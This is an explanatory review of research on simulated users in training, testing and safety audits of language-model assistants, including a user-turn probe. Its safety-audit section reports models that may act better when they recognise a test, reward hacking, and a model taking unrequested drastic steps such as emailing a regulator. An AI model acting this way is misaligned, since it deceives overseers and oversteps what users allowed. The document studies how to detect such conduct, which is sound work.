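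Some rankings would conflict even if every measurement were perfect. A customer who opens with a name and phone number breaks a rule in UserProxyBench, but many real customers might begin the same way. An airline testing whether its agent asks for a missing user ID needs a simulated customer who withholds the ID when told to, even if most passengers would volunteer it. To predict how many passengers will end up with the right booking, the airline needs a simulator whose success rates match those of people on similar tasks. Neither natural messages nor perfect obedience would show that the rates match.

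## What happens to assistants tested or trained on simulated users?

In testing, an unrealistic simulated customer makes the benchmark score wrong but doesn't change the agent. Agents succeed too often with most simulators, and changing only the simulator can move the reward by 15.2 points. In training, the simulated customer's replies affect which of the assistant's habits are rewarded, so the assistant can learn habits from the simulator's errors.

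In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and an environment responds. The assistant's answers are the actions, and the simulated user is part of the environment. The assistant writes an answer, the simulator replies, and after a few turns a judge or a program scores the conversation. Training then makes the answers in high-scoring conversations more likely. The simulator usually doesn't give the score, but its replies determine how the conversation continues after each answer.

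Suppose the airline agent can either rebook a flight at once or first ask which date the customer wants. A correct booking scores 1, and asking the question subtracts 0.1. If the simulated customer always gives the date in the opening message, rebooking at once scores 1 and asking scores 0.9, so the agent learns not to ask. Now suppose half of real customers leave out the date, and the agent guesses wrong whenever they do. Rebooking at once then scores 0.5 on average, while asking still scores 0.9. The agent has learned the worse habit, even though every message from the simulator may have looked plausible.

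### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, designed a training method around the later effects of an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly rewards each answer on its own, which favours a complete-looking answer over a question. (Shekkizhar and colleagues later used collaborative training of this kind to see whether it changes the results of their probe.)

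The method starts from an unfinished conversation and a goal that only the simulated user has. The assistant writes a possible answer. It then continues the conversation for a few turns with a prompted simulator, GPT-4o-mini, and repeats this to sample several continuations. Each resulting conversation receives a score:

R = S − min(λ · tokens, 1) + J.

S measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. The middle term penalises long conversations, and λ sets how strongly. J is an LLM judge's rating of the interaction from 0 to 1. The average R over the sampled continuations is the answer's "multiturn-aware reward". Training makes answers with high averages more likely, either by adjusting the model directly towards higher rewards or by showing it pairs of better and worse answers.

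In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One answer gives code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. Another asks about the user's preferences. A judge that scores only the immediate answer gives the code a higher score, but the multiturn-aware reward is higher for the question because the simulated user's reply leads to a correct function.

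The best version of the trained assistant, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, solved 16.5 percent of a set of hard maths problems when working with simulated users. The same model solved 12.5 percent when Wu and colleagues only prompted it to ask questions, without training it. On a separate set of questions, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent before training. But it also asked on about 28 percent of the clear ones, up from about 10 percent.

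The original human study recruited 201 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each wrote a document with the untrained model, the prompted model or the trained one. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 percent. The first figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9 percent of participants using CollabLLM gave their document a score of 9 to 10, compared with 39.3 percent of those using the untrained model. The average ratings differed much less. According to Microsoft's article on the method, *CollabLLM*, the trained model scored higher than the better of the two alternatives by 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, on a ten-point scale. With about 67 people per assistant, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The study also used only one simulator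 in training, so it could not show whether a more realistic one would have produced a better assistant.

### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of the same assistant against different simulators, all built on Qwen2.5-14B. Three were prompted with instructions adapted from CollabLLM. The first wrote every user message, including the opening one. The second began with a real user's opening message from WildChat and wrote the rest. The third did the same but also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the fourth simulator, SFTUser, on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, and it also began with real opening messages.

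The assistant was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Each training run included about 100,000 conversations, with up to five user messages per conversation. Two LLM judges rated the helpfulness of each conversation from 0 to 10. The judges were given the user's intent, which was hidden from the assistant. The starting model, judges and training algorithm were the same for every simulator.

For the human study, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants saw answers from two assistants side by side, chose one, and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns. A win rate of 50 percent means no overall preference, and ties count as half a win.

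| Comparison | Win rate (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with SFTUser, against the untrained assistant | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with SFTUser, against trained with the simplest prompted simulator | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |
| Trained with the simplest prompted simulator, against the untrained assistant | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |

Training with the prompted simulator made no detectable difference to people's preferences. Training with SFTUser helped moderately, but people still chose the untrained assistant about four times in ten. They compared single answers, and the study did not measure whether their finished documents were better.

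The new study shows that training against a prompted simulator can fail to help people, but not that it always will. Its prompted simulator used instructions from CollabLLM, but the result doesn't refute that paper. CollabLLM used a larger assistant and a different model as the simulator, and its reward included task success and brevity as well as a judge's rating.

Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. Each task has a checklist, and three LLM judges not used in training decide which items an answer satisfies. They also had every assistant talk to simulators that were not used to train it. One of these, SFTUser2, was a user model trained on a separate set of WildChat conversations. The last three columns give the training judges' scores, rescaled to 0 to 100.

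| Assistant trained with | WildBench items satisfied (%) | Score with simplest prompted simulator | Score with SFTUser | Score with SFTUser2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator (untrained) | 51.1 | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Prompted, invented opening | 53.6 | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Prompted, real opening | 56.6 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Prompted, real opening and persona | 57.7 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
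| SFTUser | 61.5 | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the simplest prompted simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator but only 72.9 with SFTUser. Part of this drop occurred because SFTUser is harder for every assistant. The untrained assistant also lost 7.6 points. It is fairer to compare assistants on the same simulator. With the prompted simulator, the assistant trained on prompted conversations scored almost the same as the one trained with SFTUser, but with SFTUser it scored 9.6 points lower. The assistant trained with SFTUser had the highest score with every simulator, including those it wasn't trained with.

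Suh and colleagues suggest that such tests could be a practical substitute for human studies. The tests ranked the three assistants from the human study in an order compatible with people's preferences, but they greatly exaggerated the benefit of training with the prompted simulator. With SFTUser as the user, the assistant trained with that simulator scored 12 points above the untrained one, whereas people had no preference between them. The tests used the same judges as training, so the assistant may have learned to write answers that these judges like, which changing the simulated user would not reveal. On WildBench, with different judges, it led by only 2.5 points.

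### Realistic replies or better opening messages?

The human study compared the simplest prompted simulator, which invents its opening message, with SFTUser, which uses a real one, so the two differ in more than the realism of their replies. On WildBench, the assistants trained with them scored 7.9 points apart. Real openings account for 3.0 of those points, personas for another 1.1, and the change to SFTUser for the remaining 3.8. Realistic replies may therefore explain only about half of the WildBench difference. The human results can't be divided this way because people never tried the assistants trained with the intermediate simulators.

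SFTUser also ended conversations much as real users do, while the prompted simulators almost never ended them, so the assistants were trained on conversations of different lengths. SFTUser is more varied and less cooperative than a prompted simulator, and an assistant might benefit from variety even if the simulated users weren't especially lifelike. SFTUser appears to be SFTUser-14B, which did poorly in the tests by Gul and colleagues, so a simulator can evidently be useful for training and still fail a strict test of realism.

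This assistant was trained only once with each simulator, so the confidence intervals cover chance differences between tasks or participants, but not between training runs. It helps that Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller assistant and the simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench.

It is unclear whether training an assistant requires a simulator at all. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write the next answer in real WildChat conversations, with the same judges but no simulated user. It satisfied 61.0 percent of the WildBench items, compared with 61.5 percent for the assistant trained with SFTUser, and head-to-head comparisons found no clear winner. WildBench suits this method because it also tests a single answer in a fixed conversation. In conversations with simulators, the SFTUser-trained assistant led by 0.9 to 2.2 points. However, no people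 compared the two assistants, so it is unknown whether they would prefer the one trained with a simulator. The answer matters to developers because they need real conversations to build SFTUser anyway.

Larger trained user models produced better assistants. When SFTUser grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the share of WildBench items the assistant satisfied rose from 61.5 to 64.8 percent. Size may also help prompted simulators, although Suh and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. An assistant trained with a prompted 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version 53.3 percent of the time, and the confidence interval (50.6 to 56.0) lies just above chance.

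The advantage of a trained user model was much smaller in a later experiment by Naous and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and began every conversation with a real opening message. The assistant satisfied 28.8 percent of the WildBench items before training, 39.8 percent after training with a prompted simulator, and 40.6 percent after training with a fine-tuned one. That is a 0.8-point advantage for the fine-tuned simulator, compared with 5.1 points in the most similar comparison by Suh and colleagues, which also used a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and real openings. Naous and colleagues used much smaller simulators and rewarded every answer separately, either of which could explain the smaller advantage.

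In the same experiment, Naous and colleagues used their simulator with private thoughts and ratings to supply the reward. The assistant reached 41.4 percent, about the same as with an external judge (41.1), using less than half the computation. However, the simulator produces both the user's replies and the score, so no separate judge can correct its mistakes during training.

### Simulated users in safety audits

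Safety tests also use simulated users to find out whether a model will deceive, flatter or help with something harmful. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model receives a short instruction describing what to test. It writes the user's messages to the target model and invents the results of the target's tool calls. A judge model then scores the transcript for misconduct.

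The auditor has to invent a believable situation as it goes along. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* identifies this as a source of contrived events and inconsistencies that can reveal the situation is a test.

The audits in that 2026 paper start from real coding sessions instead. In some ordinary Petri audits, the target finds documents that prove wrongdoing, is bluntly told to ignore them, and cannot reach any colleague. Each of these could happen at a real company, but together they look like a test of whether the model will report the wrongdoing.

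Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test and not in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so the test may underestimate its misconduct. Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term interaction awareness for a separate ability, which is writing a user reaction grounded in the preceding answer. A high score on one is no evidence of the other. For example, an airline agent might recognise from a customer's tidy messages that the customer is simulated but be unable to write a plausible customer reply to its own offer, or it might write a good reply without suspecting a test.

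In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measure evaluation awareness in two ways. An LLM judge looks for places where the target model says it suspects a test, which gives a lower bound, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. They also show the target an audit transcript next to a real one and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so 50 percent would mean it can't tell them apart. This comparison probably gives something closer to an upper bound on awareness, because the question prompts the model to look for signs of a test.

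### Does a more realistic audit change the result?

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make audits more realistic, including a filter that scores each of the auditor's actions and sends low-scoring ones back for revision. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) instead gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking, where a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly. These audits therefore gave no clear evidence that the models had been behaving better because they recognised the test.

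Ahlqvist and colleagues worked on making the auditor's messages and simulated tool results more realistic. Before each action, the auditor drafts four versions. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks whichever of the two looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in pairs, and the audit continues with the winner.

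| Target | Realism win rate, standard Petri (%) | Realism win rate, revised actions (%) | Misconduct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | Rose |

These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the target model both chose the most realistic actions and judged the finished transcripts. But separate judges found that the targets voiced less suspicion. In a variant with eleven rounds of revision, the average suspicion score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.13 to 0.02 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.19 to less than 0.01 for Opus 4.7.

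The revisions also changed what the simulated users asked for, so the changes in misconduct don't show that the targets had been hiding it. The users' requests became less blunt and built up more gradually. Sonnet 4.6 refused when a user announced a harmful aim, but often went along when the same harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's score had come largely from drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. The revised audits no longer created the situations that triggered those steps. The revised audits also followed their original instructions less closely, especially with GPT-5.5.

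Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran longer audits, using about as much computing as the revised, more realistic ones. The longer audits had up to 235 auditor turns instead of 30, and several attempts at each scenario. The worst attempt revealed more misconduct than the revised audits did, but was much less realistic. The researchers recommend longer audits for finding as much misconduct as possible with current models, and more realistic ones when a model might be adjusting its behaviour for the test.

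The user's messages are only part of what gives an audit away. In coding audits, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the target inside real programming software, such as Claude Code, without changing the auditor's method. The realism win rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9 to 21 percent, but the target voiced suspicion about as often as before. They also had the auditor recreate 50 ordinary coding sessions, starting from the real user's first message, so that neither the task nor the opening could look suspicious. Even then, with the better of the two methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the recreation over the original less than 20 percent of the time.

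## How does user-turn generation work as a probe, and what did it find?

Shekkizhar and colleagues published the user-turn probe in April 2026. They have a model write a user message, check whether the message reacts to the preceding answer, and use the result to describe the model. By contrast, developers who simulate users for tests, training or audits want messages that could pass for a real person's.

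### From the query to the generated reply

The model answers a query q with a response a, then generates the user turn u = M_θ([q; a]) after an open user header. Standard chat templates don't let a model continue as the user, so Shekkizhar and colleagues modified them. This requires control over the model's exact input, and they tested only open-weight models.

The probe doesn't instruct the model to act as a user, because that instruction could itself produce the behaviour the probe is looking for. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, also has a model write the next user request, but the model is told to write a natural follow-up and that a real user would be unlikely to repeat an earlier question. A model that avoids repetition under this prompt may only be following it. In the probe, the conversation and the open user header are the only cues, so the user turn the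 model writes depends on what training made likely at that point.

The model reacts to its own answer in the self-generated setting and to an answer from an existing conversation in the held-out setting. For the held-out setting, Shekkizhar and colleagues remove the conversation's final user message and have the model write a replacement. They don't check whether the replacement resembles the original. If the real airline customer accepted the cancellation and the model instead asked whether the new flight would cost more, the question would still count as a reaction to the offer.

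### Eight labels and a yes-or-no decision

A genuine follow-up is a user turn that refers to, reacts to or builds on specific content in the conversation. An LLM judge reads the query, the answer and the user turn. It then writes a short rationale, chooses one of eight labels, and marks whether the turn is a genuine follow-up. The genuine follow-up rate is the share of turns marked as genuine follow-ups. The current version of the paper uses GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, which replaced the smaller GPT-5.4-nano.

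The definition covers the whole conversation, including the query. A message in which an airline customer adds a detail to the original request but ignores the offer might therefore pass, even though it wouldn't show that the model anticipated a reaction to the offer.

One of the labels, for plausible follow-ups, was given to a user turn that Qwen3.5-9B generated after an astrophysics question. The question was about an astronaut travelling to Earth from the Large Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy. The model calculated the length of the journey. Then, in the user turn, it wrote that the problem had never stated the distance and asked, "How did you determine the distance used in your calculation?"

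Another label is for turns that restate the user's earlier message. In one example, Qwen3.5-27B had to work out how many of 20 arm-wrestling opponents John lost to if he beat 80 percent of them. It correctly answered four, then repeated the problem character for character under the user header.

A third label, meta-planning, covers the kind of reasoning a model writes before it answers. After writing a résumé for a school-leaver, GLM-4.7 began the user turn with "Here's a thinking process that leads to the suggested resume" and went on to analyse the request as if it still had to answer it.

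Another label covers turns that restate the assistant's answer, but the paper's example isn't a literal copy. After calculating that a robe needs three bolts of fibre, gpt-oss-120b used the user turn to check that its last line had the right format and that its solution had no more than six steps. This looks closer to planning than to copying. The overlap between the two labels doesn't affect the follow-up rate, since both count as failures, but it makes the counts for each type of failure less exact.

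The remaining labels are for an unrelated new task, an empty or very short message, malformed text, and anything else.

### Eleven models and seven datasets

Eight of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and range from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. Three of these eight are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion. The three models outside this family are OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Z.ai's GLM-4.7.

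In the self-generated setting, the queries come from five benchmarks with checkable answers. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths problems. IFEval (541 prompts) and IFBench (300) test whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a minimum word count. GPQA has difficult science questions written by experts, and the paper uses its Main (448) and Diamond (198) sets. Main includes all the Diamond questions, so the two results are not independent.

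The held-out conversations come from HealthBench, a set of conversations about health (1,470 examples), and Coval, which OpenAI researchers collected to study people's values. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe their Coval subset as 100 examples but report rates such as 19.4 percent, which are impossible with 100 examples. The totals in their appendix imply 93 examples, and 18 out of 93 is 19.4 percent.

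The researchers scored the GSM8K answers themselves. For GPQA Diamond and IFBench, they took each model's accuracy from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Those tests may have used different prompts or allowed more reasoning, so the published accuracy may differ from the accuracy of the answers the models reacted to. GSM8K therefore gives the cleanest comparison between solving a task and reacting to the solution.

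### Results with greedy decoding

The main results use greedy decoding. The last five columns give the genuine follow-up rate in percent.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K | GPQA Main | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 86.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
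| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5 | 0.5 | 14.7 | 13.1 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 95.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 96.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.9 | 1.4 | 14.1 | 20.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

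Across the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on GSM8K rises from 41.6 to 96.8 percent, but the follow-up rate never exceeds 1.0 percent (13 of the 1,319 problems). Five of the eight models produced no follow-ups at all. If we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones, the 95 percent interval for each of those five models' follow-up rates is 0 to about 0.3 percent.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that interaction awareness, their name for the ability to write such reactions, is decoupled from task accuracy. The GSM8K results show that a model can become much better at maths without reacting to its answers any more often. But the results show little about how the two abilities are related, because nearly all the follow-up rates are near zero, leaving almost no variation for accuracy to explain.

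Higher rates on the other benchmarks are more informative. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3.5-9B wrote follow-ups to 26 of 198 questions, or 13.1 percent (95 percent interval roughly 9 to 19 percent). The larger Qwen3.5-27B wrote 3, or 1.5 percent (interval roughly 0.5 to 4 percent), so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Both models answered one chemistry question correctly. In the user turn that came next, Qwen3.5-9B asked whether the answer had identified the right reagent, given the reaction conditions, while Qwen3.5-27B repeated the original question and its formatting instructions.

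The largest Qwen model had the opposite strengths. It wrote 29 follow-ups on IFBench (9.7 percent, with an interval of about 7 to 14) and about 57 on IFEval, but only one on GPQA Diamond. The ranking of these models therefore depends heavily on the type of question, which an average over the benchmarks would hide.

The comparison between model families also supports the claim that accuracy doesn't determine the follow-up rate. The two gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7 had similar accuracy on GPQA Diamond (61 to 67 percent and 66.4 percent), but the gpt-oss models wrote 41 and 33 follow-ups to the 198 questions, while GLM-4.7 wrote 3. The intervals for the follow-up rates of gpt-oss-120b (12 to 23 percent) and Qwen3.5-9B overlap, so these two models can't be ranked reliably.

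Some of the gpt-oss results are less certain than their intervals suggest, because the paper also reports greedy rates as the baseline for a separate experiment, and the two sets of rates don't always match. The baseline is 1.0 percent instead of 20.7 for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, 20.7 instead of 16.7 for gpt-oss-120b on the same benchmark, and 4.7 instead of 1.3 for GLM-4.7 on IFBench. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't explain the differences. The evidence that gpt-oss models react more often to science questions is stronger for gpt-oss-120b, which has a high rate in both sets of results.

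Some of these turns may also not be reactions a user would write. In the paper's example of a genuine follow-up from gpt-oss-120b, the assistant had started to work out which of several compounds are chiral (different from their mirror images). The user turn opens with the marker the model uses for its private analysis, then works through the geometry of one of the compounds. It builds on specific content in the answer, as the definition requires, but it reads like the assistant continuing its own solution, which Shekkizhar and colleagues elsewhere count as a failure. If many gpt-oss follow-ups are like this one, the family's lead on science questions comes more from continuing unfinished reasoning than from anticipating a user's reaction.

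### How each family fails

Model families tend to fail in different ways when they don't write a follow-up. The table shows the share of user turns that received each label, with all five benchmarks combined.

| Label | Qwen3.5 (%) | gpt-oss (%) | GLM-4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the user's message | 78.5 | 11.9 | 20.2 |
| Restates the assistant's answer | 0.0 | 70.2 | 23.0 |
| Meta-planning | 0.4 | 6.8 | 43.0 |
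| Empty or very short | 16.6 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Malformed text | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| New task | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Plausible follow-up | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Number of turns | 5,612 | 5,612 | 2,806 |

In the airline exchange, a typical Qwen model would ask again to change the flight. A gpt-oss model would repeat the offer to cancel and rebook, or check the offer's wording. GLM-4.7 would plan how to answer a customer who wants to change a flight.

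The Qwen column covers only two of the eight Qwen models, since its 5,612 turns are exactly twice the 2,806 queries in the five benchmarks. The two are probably Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which also represent the family elsewhere in the paper, so the column doesn't show how the smaller models usually fail. GSM8K supplies almost half of the queries, so all three columns give the most weight to maths problems.

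The two models also appear to fail differently. Qwen3.5-27B restated nearly every GSM8K problem, while Shekkizhar and colleagues report that the 397B model often wrote a single token or nothing. If nearly all of the empty and very short turns came from the larger model, they made up about a third of its output. An empty turn shows no reaction to the answer, but it is a less clear failure than a copied problem, since a satisfied user might have nothing to add.

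Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that GLM-4.7 notices the change of role but fails to adopt a user's point of view. The labels alone don't support this, because a model that ignored the user header and started a new answer would also produce meta-planning. A verbatim copy of the problem, by contrast, clearly makes no use of the answer that came after it.

### What sampling reveals

Greedy decoding can hide follow-ups that a model would often write when sampled. Suppose that, after each of the 1,319 GSM8K answers, a model gives probability 0.78 to a token that begins a copy of the problem, 0.12 to "Why" and 0.10 to "Can". Suppose also that "Why" and "Can" always lead to a genuine follow-up. Greedy decoding would produce no follow-ups, while sampling at temperature 1 would produce about 290, or 22 percent. The rate would fall to about 11 percent at temperature 0.7 and 0.3 percent at temperature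 0.3.

Qwen3.5-27B's follow-up rate on GSM8K showed a similar pattern, rising from 0.0 percent under greedy decoding to 0.1 percent at temperature 0.3, 4.5 percent at 0.7 and 22.0 percent at 1.0. The last figure is about 290 of the 1,319 problems, with an interval of roughly 20 to 24 percent. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the 22 percent estimates how much probability the model gives to follow-ups. With one sample per problem, we can't tell whether each problem had about a one-in-five chance of a follow-up or some had a much higher chance than others.

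Shekkizhar and colleagues ran the same test on the rest of the Qwen family. The table shows the models' follow-up rates in percent at temperature 1.

| Model | Parameters used per token (billions) | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 36.0 |
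| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 22.0 | 35.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 |

These rates are high enough to compare with model size, and they support the claim that larger models don't reliably have higher follow-up rates. Spearman's ρ between total parameters and follow-up rate is 0.00 on GSM8K, −0.24 on GPQA Diamond and 0.29 on IFBench. For parameters used per token, it is 0.38, 0.36 and 0.60. With eight models, a correlation needs to be above about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the data don't establish either relationship. They also don't rule out a moderate one, particularly with parameters used per token.

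The smallest model has the strangest results. On GPQA Diamond, its follow-up rate rose from 0.5 percent under greedy decoding to 24.2 percent at temperature 0.3 and 32.3 percent at 0.7, then fell to 16.2 percent at 1.0. That fall, from 64 follow-ups to 32, is too large to be chance. At temperature 0.7, it wrote more follow-ups on these questions than any other Qwen model, although it answers only 23.6 percent of them correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. The model can evidently write something the judge accepts as a reaction to a solution without understanding the problem.

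GLM-4.7 also reacted more often when sampled, reaching 15.2 percent on GSM8K and 35.4 percent on GPQA Diamond. The gpt-oss models were less consistent. At temperature 1, gpt-oss-120b wrote a follow-up for only one of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Both models stayed below 4 percent on IFBench at every temperature, but gpt-oss-20b reached 47 percent on GPQA Diamond (93 of 198 questions).

Shekkizhar and colleagues describe the ability as latent in the Qwen models and GLM-4.7, and say that gpt-oss hasn't learned such continuations for maths and instruction-following "at any probability". But there was one follow-up in 1,319 maths samples, so the probability there is very small but not zero. The results on GPQA Diamond also suggest that the gpt-oss models' low rates are specific to certain kinds of task, unless most of those 93 turns are leaked reasoning like the paper's example. Researchers can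 also avoid sampling altogether. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) does this by reading next-token probabilities inside an open user turn.

### Answers from existing conversations

Some models write follow-ups much more often in the held-out setting. Under greedy decoding, Qwen3.5-2B wrote follow-ups to less than 1 percent of the queries on every benchmark, but it wrote them in 36.7 percent of the held-out HealthBench conversations (about 540 of 1,470) and 19.4 percent of the held-out Coval ones. Whether the model writes a follow-up therefore depends strongly on the conversation.

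Changing the judge had its largest effect here. When Shekkizhar and colleagues labelled the same 7,815 held-out turns with both judges, the overall follow-up rate fell from 26.6 percent with GPT-5.4-nano to 18.5 percent with GPT-5.4-mini. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell from 43.0 to 16.1 percent on Coval and from 21.2 to 4.8 percent on HealthBench, and they no longer consider its earlier lead on Coval robust. The paper's discussion still gives a range of 19 to 48 percent for the two datasets, but both new figures for gpt-oss-120b fall below that range.

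The held-out conversations differ from the benchmarks in subject and form as well as in who wrote the answer, so the higher rates don't show that models react more readily to someone else's answer than to their own. Many benchmark queries are self-contained problems with one correct solution, while the people in the held-out conversations had all written another message after the answer. To separate these effects, the models would have to write their own answers to the HealthBench conversations and then react to those.

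## Does the probe measure awareness?

Shekkizhar and colleagues count follow-ups among the user turns a model writes and treat the count as evidence of the model's interaction awareness. The term implies nothing about consciousness. The claim still needs support, because a model could write a reaction, or fail to, for reasons unrelated to anticipating a user. They therefore altered the assistant's answers, and later the model itself, to see whether the follow-up rate would change.

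### Altering the answer

A user who receives half an answer has an obvious reason to respond. Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the assistant's answers to GSM8K and GPQA Diamond and had the models write the user turn again. On IFBench, they kept the whole answer and added a generic question at the end, such as "What do you think?" The table shows follow-up rates in percent, except for the last column, which shows the percentage of user turns whose wording changed at all when the question was added.

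| Model | GSM8K, full answer | GSM8K, cut off | GPQA Diamond, full answer | GPQA Diamond, cut off | IFBench, original | IFBench, with question | Turns that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.8 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 40.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.2 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 97.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 24.2 | 20.7 | 65.7 | 1.3 | 25.7 | 99.0 |
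| GLM-4.7 | 1.0 | 55.0 | 2.0 | 39.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 99.0 |

On GSM8K, GLM-4.7 went from about 13 follow-ups to about 725, and gpt-oss-120b went from none to about 320. These changes are too large to be due to chance, so what these models write under the user header depends on the answer.

Shekkizhar and colleagues say that Qwen models ignore the answer entirely, but this is true only of the 27B model. The 397B model's follow-ups on GSM8K rose from about 11 to 65. Even for the 27B model, greedy decoding shows only that a copy of the problem remained the most likely continuation. At temperature 1, this model wrote follow-ups to 22 percent of the complete GSM8K answers. Cutting off the answers could have doubled that figure while greedy decoding still produced only copies. Repeating the experiment at temperature 1 would show whether the figure rose.

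The new follow-ups are also ambiguous. Suppose the airline agent's message stops at "I can cancel the reservation and". The model might write "And what?", as a customer could, or "book you a new flight for the same day", which finishes the agent's sentence in the user's turn. Both build on specific content in the answer, so the judge could accept both. It accepted gpt-oss-120b's continuation of an unfinished chemistry solution, and cutting off an answer usually leaves something unfinished.

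Some of the rise to 55 percent may therefore come from GLM-4.7 completing the answer, particularly since it often keeps reasoning as an assistant under the user header. Researchers could test this by having the model continue the same cut-off answers under an assistant header and comparing the two sets of texts.

Adding a question avoids this problem because the answer is complete. With the question added, gpt-oss-120b's follow-ups rose from 4 to 77 on the 300 IFBench prompts, which is good evidence that a cue addressed to the user can change what the model writes. However, assistant models have learned to answer questions, so a reply to "What do you think?" may come from that habit.

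GLM-4.7 changed its wording almost every time but wrote only slightly more follow-ups. The largest Qwen model wrote fewer, dropping from 23 to 14, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the question disrupted its existing behaviour. But the same model wrote 29 follow-ups to unaltered answers in the main results, so the drop of nine isn't much larger than the unexplained difference of six between the two runs.

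The mismatched baselines matter most for gpt-oss-20b. With complete answers, its follow-up rate on GPQA Diamond was 20.7 percent in the main results but 1.0 percent in the experiment on cutting off answers. Cutting them off gave 18.7 percent, which is an increase only over the lower baseline. Small numerical differences between runs can change a greedy output, but they are very unlikely to turn 41 follow-ups into 2, so the runs probably differed in set-up or scoring. For GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b, cutting off the answers has a large effect with either baseline.

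### Training a model to collaborate

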